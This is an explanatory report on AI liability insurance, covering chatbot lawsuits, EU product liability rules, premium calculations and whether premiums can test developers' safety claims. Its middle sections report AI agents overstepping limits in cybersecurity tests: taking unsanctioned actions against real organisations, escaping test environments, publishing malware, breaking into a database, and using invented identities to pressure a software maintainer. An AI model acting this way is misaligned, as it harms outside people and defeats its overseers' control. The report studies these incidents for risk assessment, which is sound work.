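# AI liability insurance and whether its premiums can measure the gap between claimed and actual model safety

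## Who pays when AI causes harm, and how liability insurance works

Liability insurance pays the damages and legal costs that a customer owes to other people. AI liability insurance covers harm from AI systems, such as when a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a medicine or a software agent wipes a client's records. Both developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use those models in their own products or operations, can need it. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, most of the business policies these companies hold are older than generative AI and do not mention it, but insurers generally accept that they cover AI losses. Large insurers are now excluding AI from their standard policies, while a few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover it.

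People who study AI safety are interested in this market mainly as a way to check developers' safety claims. Developers publish their own accounts of their models' risks and safeguards in documents such as system cards and risk reports. Together these accounts make up a model's safety profile, which outsiders have few ways to check. An insurer that believes a false safety profile sets its premium too low and loses money on claims. The insurer's premium might therefore serve as a second opinion on how safe an AI system is. The value of that opinion depends first on which harms become insured losses, and the law mostly determines that.

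### From a harmful answer to a payment

In 2026 the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy sued OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A claim of this kind against a company with a liability policy usually proceeds in much the same way.

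The family names a defendant, chooses a legal ground and has to show that the advice caused the death. The defendant notifies its insurer, which typically pays for the lawyers and often appoints them. In many policies, those fees count toward the limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Most suits are dismissed or settled before a verdict. If the defendant owes money, it pays the first part, called the deductible. The insurer pays the rest up to the limit, and the defendant owes anything beyond that. A defendant who can't pay this remainder is judgment-proof for that amount, and the family doesn't receive it.

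The insurer may also owe nothing. Every policy has exclusions, which remove certain kinds of loss from cover, and the law adds others. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code, for example, frees insurers from paying for losses that the policyholder caused wilfully, but not for losses caused by its negligence. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases tend to allege both negligence and wilful harm. In October, the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, with claims ranging from negligence and product liability to manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. An insurer would probably have to pay if a court found negligence, but would have good grounds to refuse if it found deliberate encouragement. Some of the most serious court findings about a model may therefore never appear in insurers' losses.

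Many professional and technology policies cover claims brought during the policy year, even if the harm happened earlier, though usually not before an agreed date. A 2027 premium may therefore have to cover claims over the behaviour of a model that its developer retired in 2025.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

If the tapering schedule had come instead from an assistant that a pharmacy chain built on a developer's model, the family could sue the chain, the developer or both. Each company's potential liability would depend on the legal grounds for the claim.

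*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes negligence in American law as a breach of the general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical injury. The family would ask whether the pharmacy tested the assistant on drug questions and whether a pharmacist ever checked what it told people. They would ask the developer about the assistant's training and safeguards, and about any earlier warnings. Either company can answer that it was careful, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI has made the second argument in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

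Product liability does not formally depend on how careful the seller was. A commercial seller is liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or accompanying information. This shifts liability towards the developer and any deployer that resells the model inside its own product, but not towards a company that only uses AI in its back office, because that company isn't selling the AI. The victim still has to prove the defect. For a design defect, that often means showing that a safer design was available, which brings back much of the argument about whether the seller took enough care.

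Strict liability is liability without fault, and product liability is one form of it. American law has a harsher form for abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual and carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Victims of these activities don't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability for a subset of AI harms. They also think courts could plausibly extend the rule that employers are liable for what their employees do at work to cover AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal). The company the agent was acting for would then be liable, but it may not be obvious which company that is. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the agent. Techdirt points out that it is hard to work out which person.

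Liability also depends on how a system fails. Weil and colleagues expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability when a system isn't capable enough for its task or pursues goals that conflict with its user's, although a user who knew the system's limits and ignored them may share it. Someone who deliberately misuses a system is liable, but many misusers are judgment-proof. For example, a terrorist group that built a weapon with a model's help would not have the assets to pay its victims, and it is unsettled whether those victims could recover damages from the developer.

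The liability rule affects what an insurer has to estimate. Under strict liability, it needs to know how many people the system will injure and how badly. Under negligence, it also needs to know how often victims will prove carelessness, which may be rare for AI. Many tort scholars favour strict liability for commercial AI distributors because they think the opacity of AI decisions will ordinarily make negligence and product defects infeasible to prove. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld describes this view and argues against it in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, according to an abstract that Robinette published on a law blog. He argues that injured people often have health insurance already, so wider liability would make them pay for the same protection again through higher product prices. Strict liability could therefore leave them worse off unless it made products a good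 deal safer. This is a serious objection on grounds of cost, but strict liability still looks better for the narrower purpose of reading safety from insurance prices, because fewer injuries would be left out of the insurer's losses for lack of proof.

### The law in December 2026

American courts have only begun to decide whether chatbots fit these categories. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become obsessed with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the product liability claim, arguing that a chatbot is software and not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 the court refused, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. The court let the claim go forward but did not decide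 whether the product was defective.

No jury decided that, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in principle to settle the case along with others in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. The companies did not announce a sum. Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk and at what price, therefore got neither a precedent on liability nor a figure for what such a death costs.

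OpenAI faces the largest group of suits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought twelve of them together in February and halted them until a trial judge was in place. One is *Raine*, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT pointed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted.

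A separate federal case concerns a Connecticut man who had shared paranoid delusions with ChatGPT and killed his mother and himself. In April 2026 the judge made another procedural ruling, declining to pause or dismiss the case in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Google is still contesting the point that Character.AI lost. It argued in a motion, summarized in May by Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a proper target for product liability. As of early December 2026, none of these suits appears to have reached a verdict.

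State governments have also gone to court, and their suits bear most directly on the gap between claimed and actual safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, above all to parents. Oregon sued in November for at least $2.035 billion under its consumer protection law. Its attorney general told OPB (*Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026) that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. A developer can thus face a very large claim over what it told the public about its product, even if no victim is named. It is doubtful that an insurer would pay, since Oregon alleges wilful violations and many liability policies exclude penalties and refunds.

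The European Union's product liability rules change this month. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text said, because of a correction in the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The law blog Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Developers update their models often, so many systems already on sale could come under the new rules.

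The directive treats software as a product, and its Recital 13 treats AI developers as manufacturers, as the legal news service DataGuidance notes. Importers, some online platforms and companies that substantially modify a product can also be liable. Claimants still have to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them. But where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. This partly addresses the problem of opacity. Only natural persons can claim compensation, which covers injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. A business that loses money because an AI agent placed the wrong order has to rely on its contract or national law.

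In 2022, the European Commission made a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims over AI remain subject to each member state's own laws.

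### Who does what in the insurance market

The insurer, or carrier, issues the policy, holds capital against future claims and pays them. A broker works for the buyer, gathering information about the company, presenting it to several insurers and negotiating price and wording. The broker usually earns a commission that grows with the premium. A reinsurer insures insurers. It may take a fixed share of every policy's premiums and losses, or pay only when losses pass a certain level. Reinsurers worry most about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. This worry is acute with AI because thousands of unrelated businesses can depend on the same few models, and one fault could affect them all.

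A managing general agent underwrites policies with capital from other insurers, called carriers. It chooses the customers, sets the prices and issues policies in the carrier's name, within limits the carrier sets. Carriers use these agents for expertise they lack, and several of the start-ups that sell AI cover operate this way. The agent's staff may be the only people who examine the AI system, but the carrier and its reinsurers bear most of the loss if the staff misjudge the risk. Carriers try to give the agent a financial stake in the results by tying part of its commission to the profits on its policies, and by switching agents when results are bad.

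### Building a premium

A premium has two parts. One is the loss the insurer expects to pay, and the other is the loading, which pays for expenses, profit, capital and uncertainty:

premium = expected claims per year × expected covered cost per claim + loading

This example returns to the pharmacy chain and uses invented figures. The underwriter expects 0.04 claims a year, or one every 25 years. The policy has a $100,000 deductible, and the insurer pays up to $5 million per claim above that. Claims come in three sizes.

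| Full cost of the claim | Share of claims | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 80% | $200,000 |
| $2 million | 15% | $1.9 million |
| $20 million | 5% | $5 million |

The insurer's payments, weighted by their shares, average $695,000 per claim. Multiplying this by 0.04 gives an expected covered loss of $27,800 a year. Adding a loading of $12,200 brings the premium to $40,000.

The average full cost of a claim in this example is $1.54 million, more than twice what the insurer expects to pay. Most of the difference comes from the rare $20 million case, where the policy limit caps the insurer's payment at a quarter of the cost. If that case cost $200 million instead, the insurer's expected payment would be the same. Premiums reflect the harm that the policy covers, and because AI's worst failures could be very large, this may leave out the harm that safety researchers care about most.

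In practice, the frequency of 0.04 is the least reliable input. A car insurance underwriter can estimate it from millions of past policies, but the record for AI is short and changing. CSIS cites data from the insurance start-up Testudo Global showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. An underwriter who distrusts the estimate can raise the loading, lower the limit or turn the customer away.

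### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can change the risk it covers. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Once it has a policy, our pharmacy chain might let its pharmacists stop reviewing the assistant's answers, or switch to a cheaper and less tested model halfway through the year. Adverse selection happens before the sale, because the riskiest buyers want insurance most. An insurer that cannot tell them from careful buyers has to charge everyone an average price. Careful companies find that price too high and leave, so the insurer has to raise it for the riskier ones that remain, and in the extreme case this repeats until the market disappears.

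Insurers have long-established tools against both problems. A deductible leaves part of every loss with the policyholder, which gives it a reason to stay careful if the sum is large enough for the company to notice. Inspections let the insurer assess the risk itself, before the sale or during the policy year. The insurer can also make certain precautions a condition of cover and refuse a claim if the policyholder dropped them. For the pharmacy, a condition might be that a pharmacist approves any change of dose. Under risk-based pricing, safer customers pay less, which keeps them in the market and rewards further improvement. In many places, a material lie on the application form entitles the insurer to cancel the policy from the start.

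These tools have shaped safety practice in other industries. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of much American building law, according to CSIS. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

All of the tools except the deductible require the insurer to observe something, and insurers can observe little about AI. According to CSIS, carriers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Some carriers have begun to ask. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley require applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. But a questionnaire only collects the customer's own claims, so an insurer that bases its prices on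 the answers, or on a developer's published safety profile, adds no information of its own. Inspections of AI products would also go out of date faster than fire inspections, because a warehouse usually changes little in a few months, while an AI product may have had several new models in that time.

### Why an insurer might be the more honest judge

The hope that insurers will judge safety better than sellers rests on their incentives. A developer gains sales and investment from a reassuring safety profile straight away, and if the profile is wrong, much of the harm may fall on others. An insurer that accepts the same profile collects a premium now and pays claims later, so it wants to find any flaw before it signs. It also has a reason not to overestimate the risk, since a competitor with a better estimate can offer a lower price and take the customer. And it has to put a number on that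 risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025, in testimony quoted by CSIS, that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes, imposes performance standards, and validates operational discipline." Aon makes money from insurance, and the claim has so far been truer of fire insurance than of AI insurance. The incentive is still real, but it is to be right about losses under the insurer's own policies, which is narrower than being right about safety. An insurer that cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one can protect itself just as well by declining to cover either.

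## What a premium could reveal about a developer's safety claims

Frontier developers provide long, detailed safety profiles of their models. An insurer's price could serve as a second opinion to compare with the developers' own assessments.

### What developers publish and who checks it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issues a system card with every model it releases. It also expects to publish a risk report every three to six months that analyses catastrophic risks more broadly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is more than 300 pages long. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small group of vetted partners.

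Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk is roughly the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The rating appeared as "low" in the card's summary for the first two weeks, until the company corrected it to match the main text. Anthropic also disclosed that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task.

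Outsiders do some of the checking. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that the model did not sabotage safety research unless the testers had already started it on sabotage. Both organizations depend on developers for access. When Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models for a joint report (METR 2026), each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose.

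### Where the published accounts fell short

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests for this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it near zero. Five employees first chose a less reassuring answer, and the company followed up with them, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR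 called that inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question.

This was a small error in a specific published claim, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. A premium might therefore not have reflected the weak evidence at all. The public learned of the problem only because Anthropic let METR publish the review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

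AISI found more serious trouble on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were attempting a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

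The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and errors in some of the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The episode does not contradict the June system card, since Anthropic had disclosed occasional reckless actions. The company had also reported finding no long-running strategic deception, but that finding concerned use by its own staff. Still, AISI had tested the same model for Anthropic before its release, and it wrote that the behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

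Anthropic eventually identified four incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic began looking after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, an episode that led to the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to their instructions, the Claude models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

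In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It withdrew that account in September (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that its targets were real, and it mostly carried on when researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence. Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

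In mid-August Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The June rating had lasted about two months. An insurer that had relied on it for a one-year policy would normally have had to wait until the next summer to change its price. The insurer might not have wanted to change it, though, because Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A policy for a business that uses Fable 5 covers the model with those safeguards on.

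Much of this is public because Anthropic chose to publish it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came to view the company's risk reports favorably for that reason, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An independently set premium would mainly be useful for checking that presumption.

### From a premium to a failure rate

Insurers have an incentive to price accurately. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, also point out that a promise to pay for failures is a credible signal of quality, because it is expensive for a company whose product fails often. They give the example of Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and whose rivals made similar promises within months. Smaller vendors buy insurance to make their promises equally credible.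 Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, a start-up that sets standards for insuring AI systems, and Trout consults for it, so all three have a stake in the idea. They concede that nobody yet has a good model of the risks from frontier systems.

An example with invented figures shows how the inference would work. A developer claims that its model causes one harmful failure per 10 million sessions. Customers run 50 million sessions a year, so the claim implies five failures a year. If each failure costs the insurer $200,000, the expected loss is $1 million. The insurer, however, charges a premium of $6 million, made up of $4 million for expected losses and $2 million of loading. At $200,000 each, $4 million pays for 20 failures, so the insurer must believe that the model fails four times as often as the developer claims.

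An outsider who sees only the $6 million has to work backwards:

implied failure rate = (premium − loading) ÷ (sessions per year × share of failures that become paid claims × average payment per claim)

The answer depends heavily on what the outsider assumes. Every row below fits the same $6 million premium.

| Loading | Sessions per year | Failures that become paid claims | Insurer pays per claim | Implied failure rate | Multiple of the developer's claim |
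|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 50 million | All | $200,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 4 |
| $2 million | 50 million | Half | $200,000 | 1 in 1.25 million | 8 |
| $2 million | 50 million | All | $50,000 | 1 in 625,000 | 16 |
| $2 million | 200 million | All | $200,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| $5 million | 50 million | All | $200,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The premium could therefore mean that the developer's stated failure rate is exactly right or that it is one-sixteenth of the true rate. A payment of $50,000 per claim could reflect a large deductible or a low limit. Usage of 200 million sessions might mean only that the product had become popular.

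The same unknowns can change a model's premium even when the model stays the same. An exclusion for claims over self-harm would lower the premium and leave the chatbot just as dangerous. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen what a gunman would do, insurers would expect to pay fewer claims of that kind. The EU's new product liability rules push premiums up because they make some defects easier to prove. If they raised the share of failures that lead to paid claims from half to three quarters, the expected loss would rise by 50 percent.

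The example also assumes a more precise claim than developers usually make. "Very low" is not a rate, and the rates that developers do publish mostly come from constructed tests. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of trials. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world, and an underwriter could not multiply them by a customer's number of sessions to estimate the number of insurance claims. Developers would need to publish failure rates in ordinary use before anyone could calculate the gap directly.

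### Harm that never becomes a claim

The share of failures that become paid claims is probably the hardest input to estimate, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool may never learn that software made the decision, and someone who loses $80 to a chatbot's bad advice is unlikely to hire a lawyer. In medicine, the Harvard Medical Practice Study compared hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims in New York and found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. If the share for AI were 2 percent, the $6 million premium in the example would imply a failure rate 200 times the one the developer claims.

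Insurers may also pay to defend lawsuits that the developer wins. A developer that attracts many weak lawsuits because it is famous would then pay a higher premium than an obscure competitor with the same model.

The gap between harm and liability is widest for near misses. AISI described its July incident as the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But the maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no harm, so there was probably nothing for a liability insurer to pay. An insurer that set its prices from past claims would not have taken the incident into account. To do so, it would have to read the test results and judge how likely a similar incident was among its own customers.

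### Gallagher Re on models that insurers cannot test

*Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, examines that judgment. The fourth way is restricted release, which the report treats as a new category alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary models. Its example is the earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic released in April only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Pocock (2026), Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, asks what reinsurers should do when developers keep their most capable models from the people who would normally evaluate them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* gives the report's answer as "If a model cannot be tested, insurers end up pricing uncertainty rather than risk."

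Published test scores often can't help an underwriter tell a good risk from a bad one. Many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are now saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives two examples: about 95 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of advanced science, and about 98 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a programming test. Saturation also led Anthropic to stop relying on its automated research tasks to rule out danger, after Mythos 5 passed the company's top human threshold on all but one of them.

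Harder benchmarks would help only a little, because they measure accuracy on fixed tasks and insurers need to know how a model fails. A model with a high score can still invent facts or misread an instruction in a way that gets its user sued. Developers increasingly train on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Gallagher Re also worries that developers who pursue high scores on the same benchmarks will end up with similar models, which may fail together. Current tests do not measure this accumulation risk, but an insurer with many customers on one model still has to hold capital against it. The premium loading that pays for this capital does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

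Restricted release hinders insurers' testing less than the report suggests, at least when they cover deployers. AISI tested the April model, and two months later Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, so insurers can test the version that most customers use. The problem is more serious when the insured company is the developer. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased system, which the company calls "Model 2", for coding and other work. If that system caused harm, an insurer covering Anthropic could have to pay for damage from a model it had never been able to examine.

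Testing is also cheap compared with a large premium. Gallagher Re puts the cost of running one independent set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 at just under $5,000. It is harder to know what the results mean for insurance claims. Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers who wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership article, says an underwriter needs a measurable signal that tracks how often losses occur, how large they are and how they add up across many customers, and he has not seen anyone demonstrate this publicly. He also explains why some insurers prefer not to look for weaknesses. At a cyber insurance agency where he worked, an underwriter who found a weakness in a client's network and did nothing could expose the agency to a lawsuit.

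If insurers can't tell models apart, Pocock expects them to fall back on "scale and brand as proxies for safety" (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). A low premium would then indicate little more than the developer's size and name recognition. If insurers instead charged more for models they could not test, a high premium might reflect secrecy as much as danger. That would still be useful information, and the higher price would give developers a reason to grant testers access.

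### What an outsider would need to see

To turn one premium into a failure rate, an outsider needs the number of sessions it covers and the full terms, including the deductible, limits and exclusions. They also need an estimate of the loading, which insurers rarely reveal for a single policy. Comparing quotes can make up for some of this missing information. Suppose one insurer offers two developers identical terms for the same number of sessions, and charges the first $6 million and the second $3 million. If the loading is the same proportion of both premiums, and failures lead to paid claims equally often and at the same average cost, the outsider can infer that the insurer thinks the first model fails twice as often, without knowing either rate. Quotes from several insurers would help further, because the lowest bid usually wins the business and may come from the insurer that has most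 underestimated the risk.

Very little of this is public in the United States, where each state regulates insurance separately. Carriers with a state licence, known as admitted carriers, generally have to file their rates and policy wording with the state's insurance department, and anyone can read many of these filings online. Many states relax these filing requirements for large commercial customers. Surplus lines carriers, which take on unusual risks that admitted carriers decline, generally don't have to file their rates. Even a public filing contains a pricing formula rather than any particular customer's premium, and the formula often leaves the underwriter room to adjust the price.

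Insurers and buyers keep premiums private. Insurers don't want competitors to copy their pricing, and buyers don't want plaintiffs' lawyers to know how much coverage they have. In a federal lawsuit, the defendant usually has to show the other side any policy that might pay the judgment, but this doesn't make the policy public. Canada has made some premiums for directors' insurance public, which has let researchers compare them with how well the companies are run.

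The formulas open to inspection may not contain much information about AI either. According to Proeve, insurers such as Hartford and Hiscox price standard cover for technology companies on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, without assessing how the AI behaves. The few specialists that test AI systems or study AI lawsuits sell mainly through Lloyd's of London, which does most of its American business as surplus lines.

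## Munich Re's cover for AI that misses its promised error rate

Munich Re, a German company and one of the world's largest reinsurers, is among the few insurers that test an AI system before pricing cover for it. It has done so since late 2018, when it launched a line of cover called aiSure. The customer and the insurer agree on how to measure the model's errors and on a threshold, and the policy pays if the model does worse than that threshold. The product had few buyers at first, as Banham recounts in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (2022), but business picked up enough for Munich Re to form a dedicated AI team in 2021.

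A vendor seeking this cover must promise a numerical error rate, not a rating such as "very low", and Munich Re loses money if the model can't meet it.

### Performance guarantees and liability policies

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from February 2024, describes two kinds of cover for AI that performs poorly. Contractual Liabilities is for vendors that guarantee their model's performance to customers, for example by promising that a fraud detector will catch at least 99 percent of fraudulent transactions. If the detector falls short, Munich Re pays the compensation the vendor owes its customers. Own Damages covers the losses of companies that rely on AI in their own operations, such as a carmaker whose model does the final quality check.

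Other aiSure policies insure liability to third parties. General Liability covers, for example, lawsuits alleging that a hiring model discriminated against a protected group, and IP Liability covers copyright suits over AI-generated output.

The two performance covers don't depend on anyone suing. A missed fraud counts against the guarantee as soon as the customer finds it. With liability cover, Munich Re concedes in its white paper, the owner of a model that does well on the agreed fairness measure can still lose a discrimination suit. An insurer setting a liability premium therefore has to guess how courts will rule, which it can mostly avoid when pricing a performance guarantee.

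### From test data to a price

Munich Re first asks how the customer built the model. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) lists questions about the business problem, the data, the training, and the plans for monitoring and updates. Underwriters then examine the model's results, including stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of cases. They use this record to estimate how likely the model is to underperform, and by how much. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium.

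The underwriters don't need to understand the model's inner workings. Michael Berger, then head of the AI insurance team, said in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* that the approach works for any black box, provided the customer is cooperative and transparent. Munich Re borrowed the idea from reinsurance, where a reinsurer expects some losses from the policies it covers and charges for the risk that losses exceed that expectation. With AI, Munich Re charges for the risk that a model makes more errors than expected.

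One of Munich Re's statistical methods is public. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) estimate how often a prediction, such as one of a battery's health, will miss by more than an agreed margin. They hold back cases with known outcomes and record how far the model missed on each. For each new input, they calculate the share of those misses that would put the true answer outside the margin, then average these shares over many inputs. They prove that the basic version of this estimate is, on average, no lower than the true failure rate, so an insurer that used it would tend to charge slightly too much rather than too little.

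The threshold differs from policy to policy. Since February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic has sold cover built on aiSure, with limits of up to €15 million. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic bases the threshold on the specific model and the vendor's guarantee. Podcast notes from Data Science Conversations mention guarantees of 99.9 percent for detecting card fraud and 100 percent for finding faults in solar panels.

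MKIII, one of the named customers, is a start-up that serves American credit unions and community banks with a model that predicts which borrowers will default. According to Munich Re's *Case Study*, the model weighs more than 4,000 variables per borrower, and aiSure covers MKIII's losses when its predictions are inaccurate. Lucas explains in *AI makes mistakes?*, a summary of a Financial Times report, that cover for MKIII's mortgage lenders pays for "excess errors". These are defaults beyond the model's forecast that happen because the model was wrong rather than because of a recession or a rise in interest rates. Lenders value the cover partly because it lets them hold less capital against their loans.

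### What a larger test is worth

Suppose a vendor promises that its model will get at most 5 percent of cases wrong. It tests the model on 2,000 cases with known answers, and the model gets 90 of them wrong, or 4.5 percent. The true rate could be higher, because 2,000 cases are only a sample. The standard error, which measures how far a sample of this size typically strays from the truth, is:

√(0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points

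The promised rate is 0.5 points, or about 1.08 standard errors, above the test result. If the underwriter knows nothing else about the model, the true rate has roughly a 14 percent chance of exceeding 5 percent. If the vendor had tested 20,000 cases and found the same 4.5 percent, the standard error would be 0.15 points and the chance would be about 0.03 percent.

Suppose the customer runs a million cases a year and the policy pays $1,000 for every error beyond the promised rate. The expected payment depends on the probability that the true error rate exceeds the promised rate and on the size of the excess.

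| Promised maximum | Cases tested | Chance that the true rate is higher | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 14% | $330,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 0.03% | Under $200 |
| 6% | 2,000 | 0.06% | Under $1,000 |

The test result is 4.5 percent in every row, so a premium can be high because the vendor has little evidence or low because it promised an error rate that is easy to meet. To learn about the model from the premium, an outsider also needs to know the promised rate and the size of the test. The arrangement does reward testing, since another 18,000 cases would save this vendor's insurer about $330,000 a year in expected payments.

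### When the cases in use differ from the test

A larger test does not protect the insurer if the customer's cases differ from the test cases. Suppose 80 percent of the test cases were easy, with an error rate of 2.5 percent, and 20 percent were hard, with an error rate of 12.5 percent. The combined error rate is the 4.5 percent in the example. If 40 percent of the customer's cases are hard, the rate rises to 6.5 percent. The insurer then pays $15 million for 15,000 excess errors, though an insurer that trusted the 20,000-case test would have charged almost nothing for the policy.

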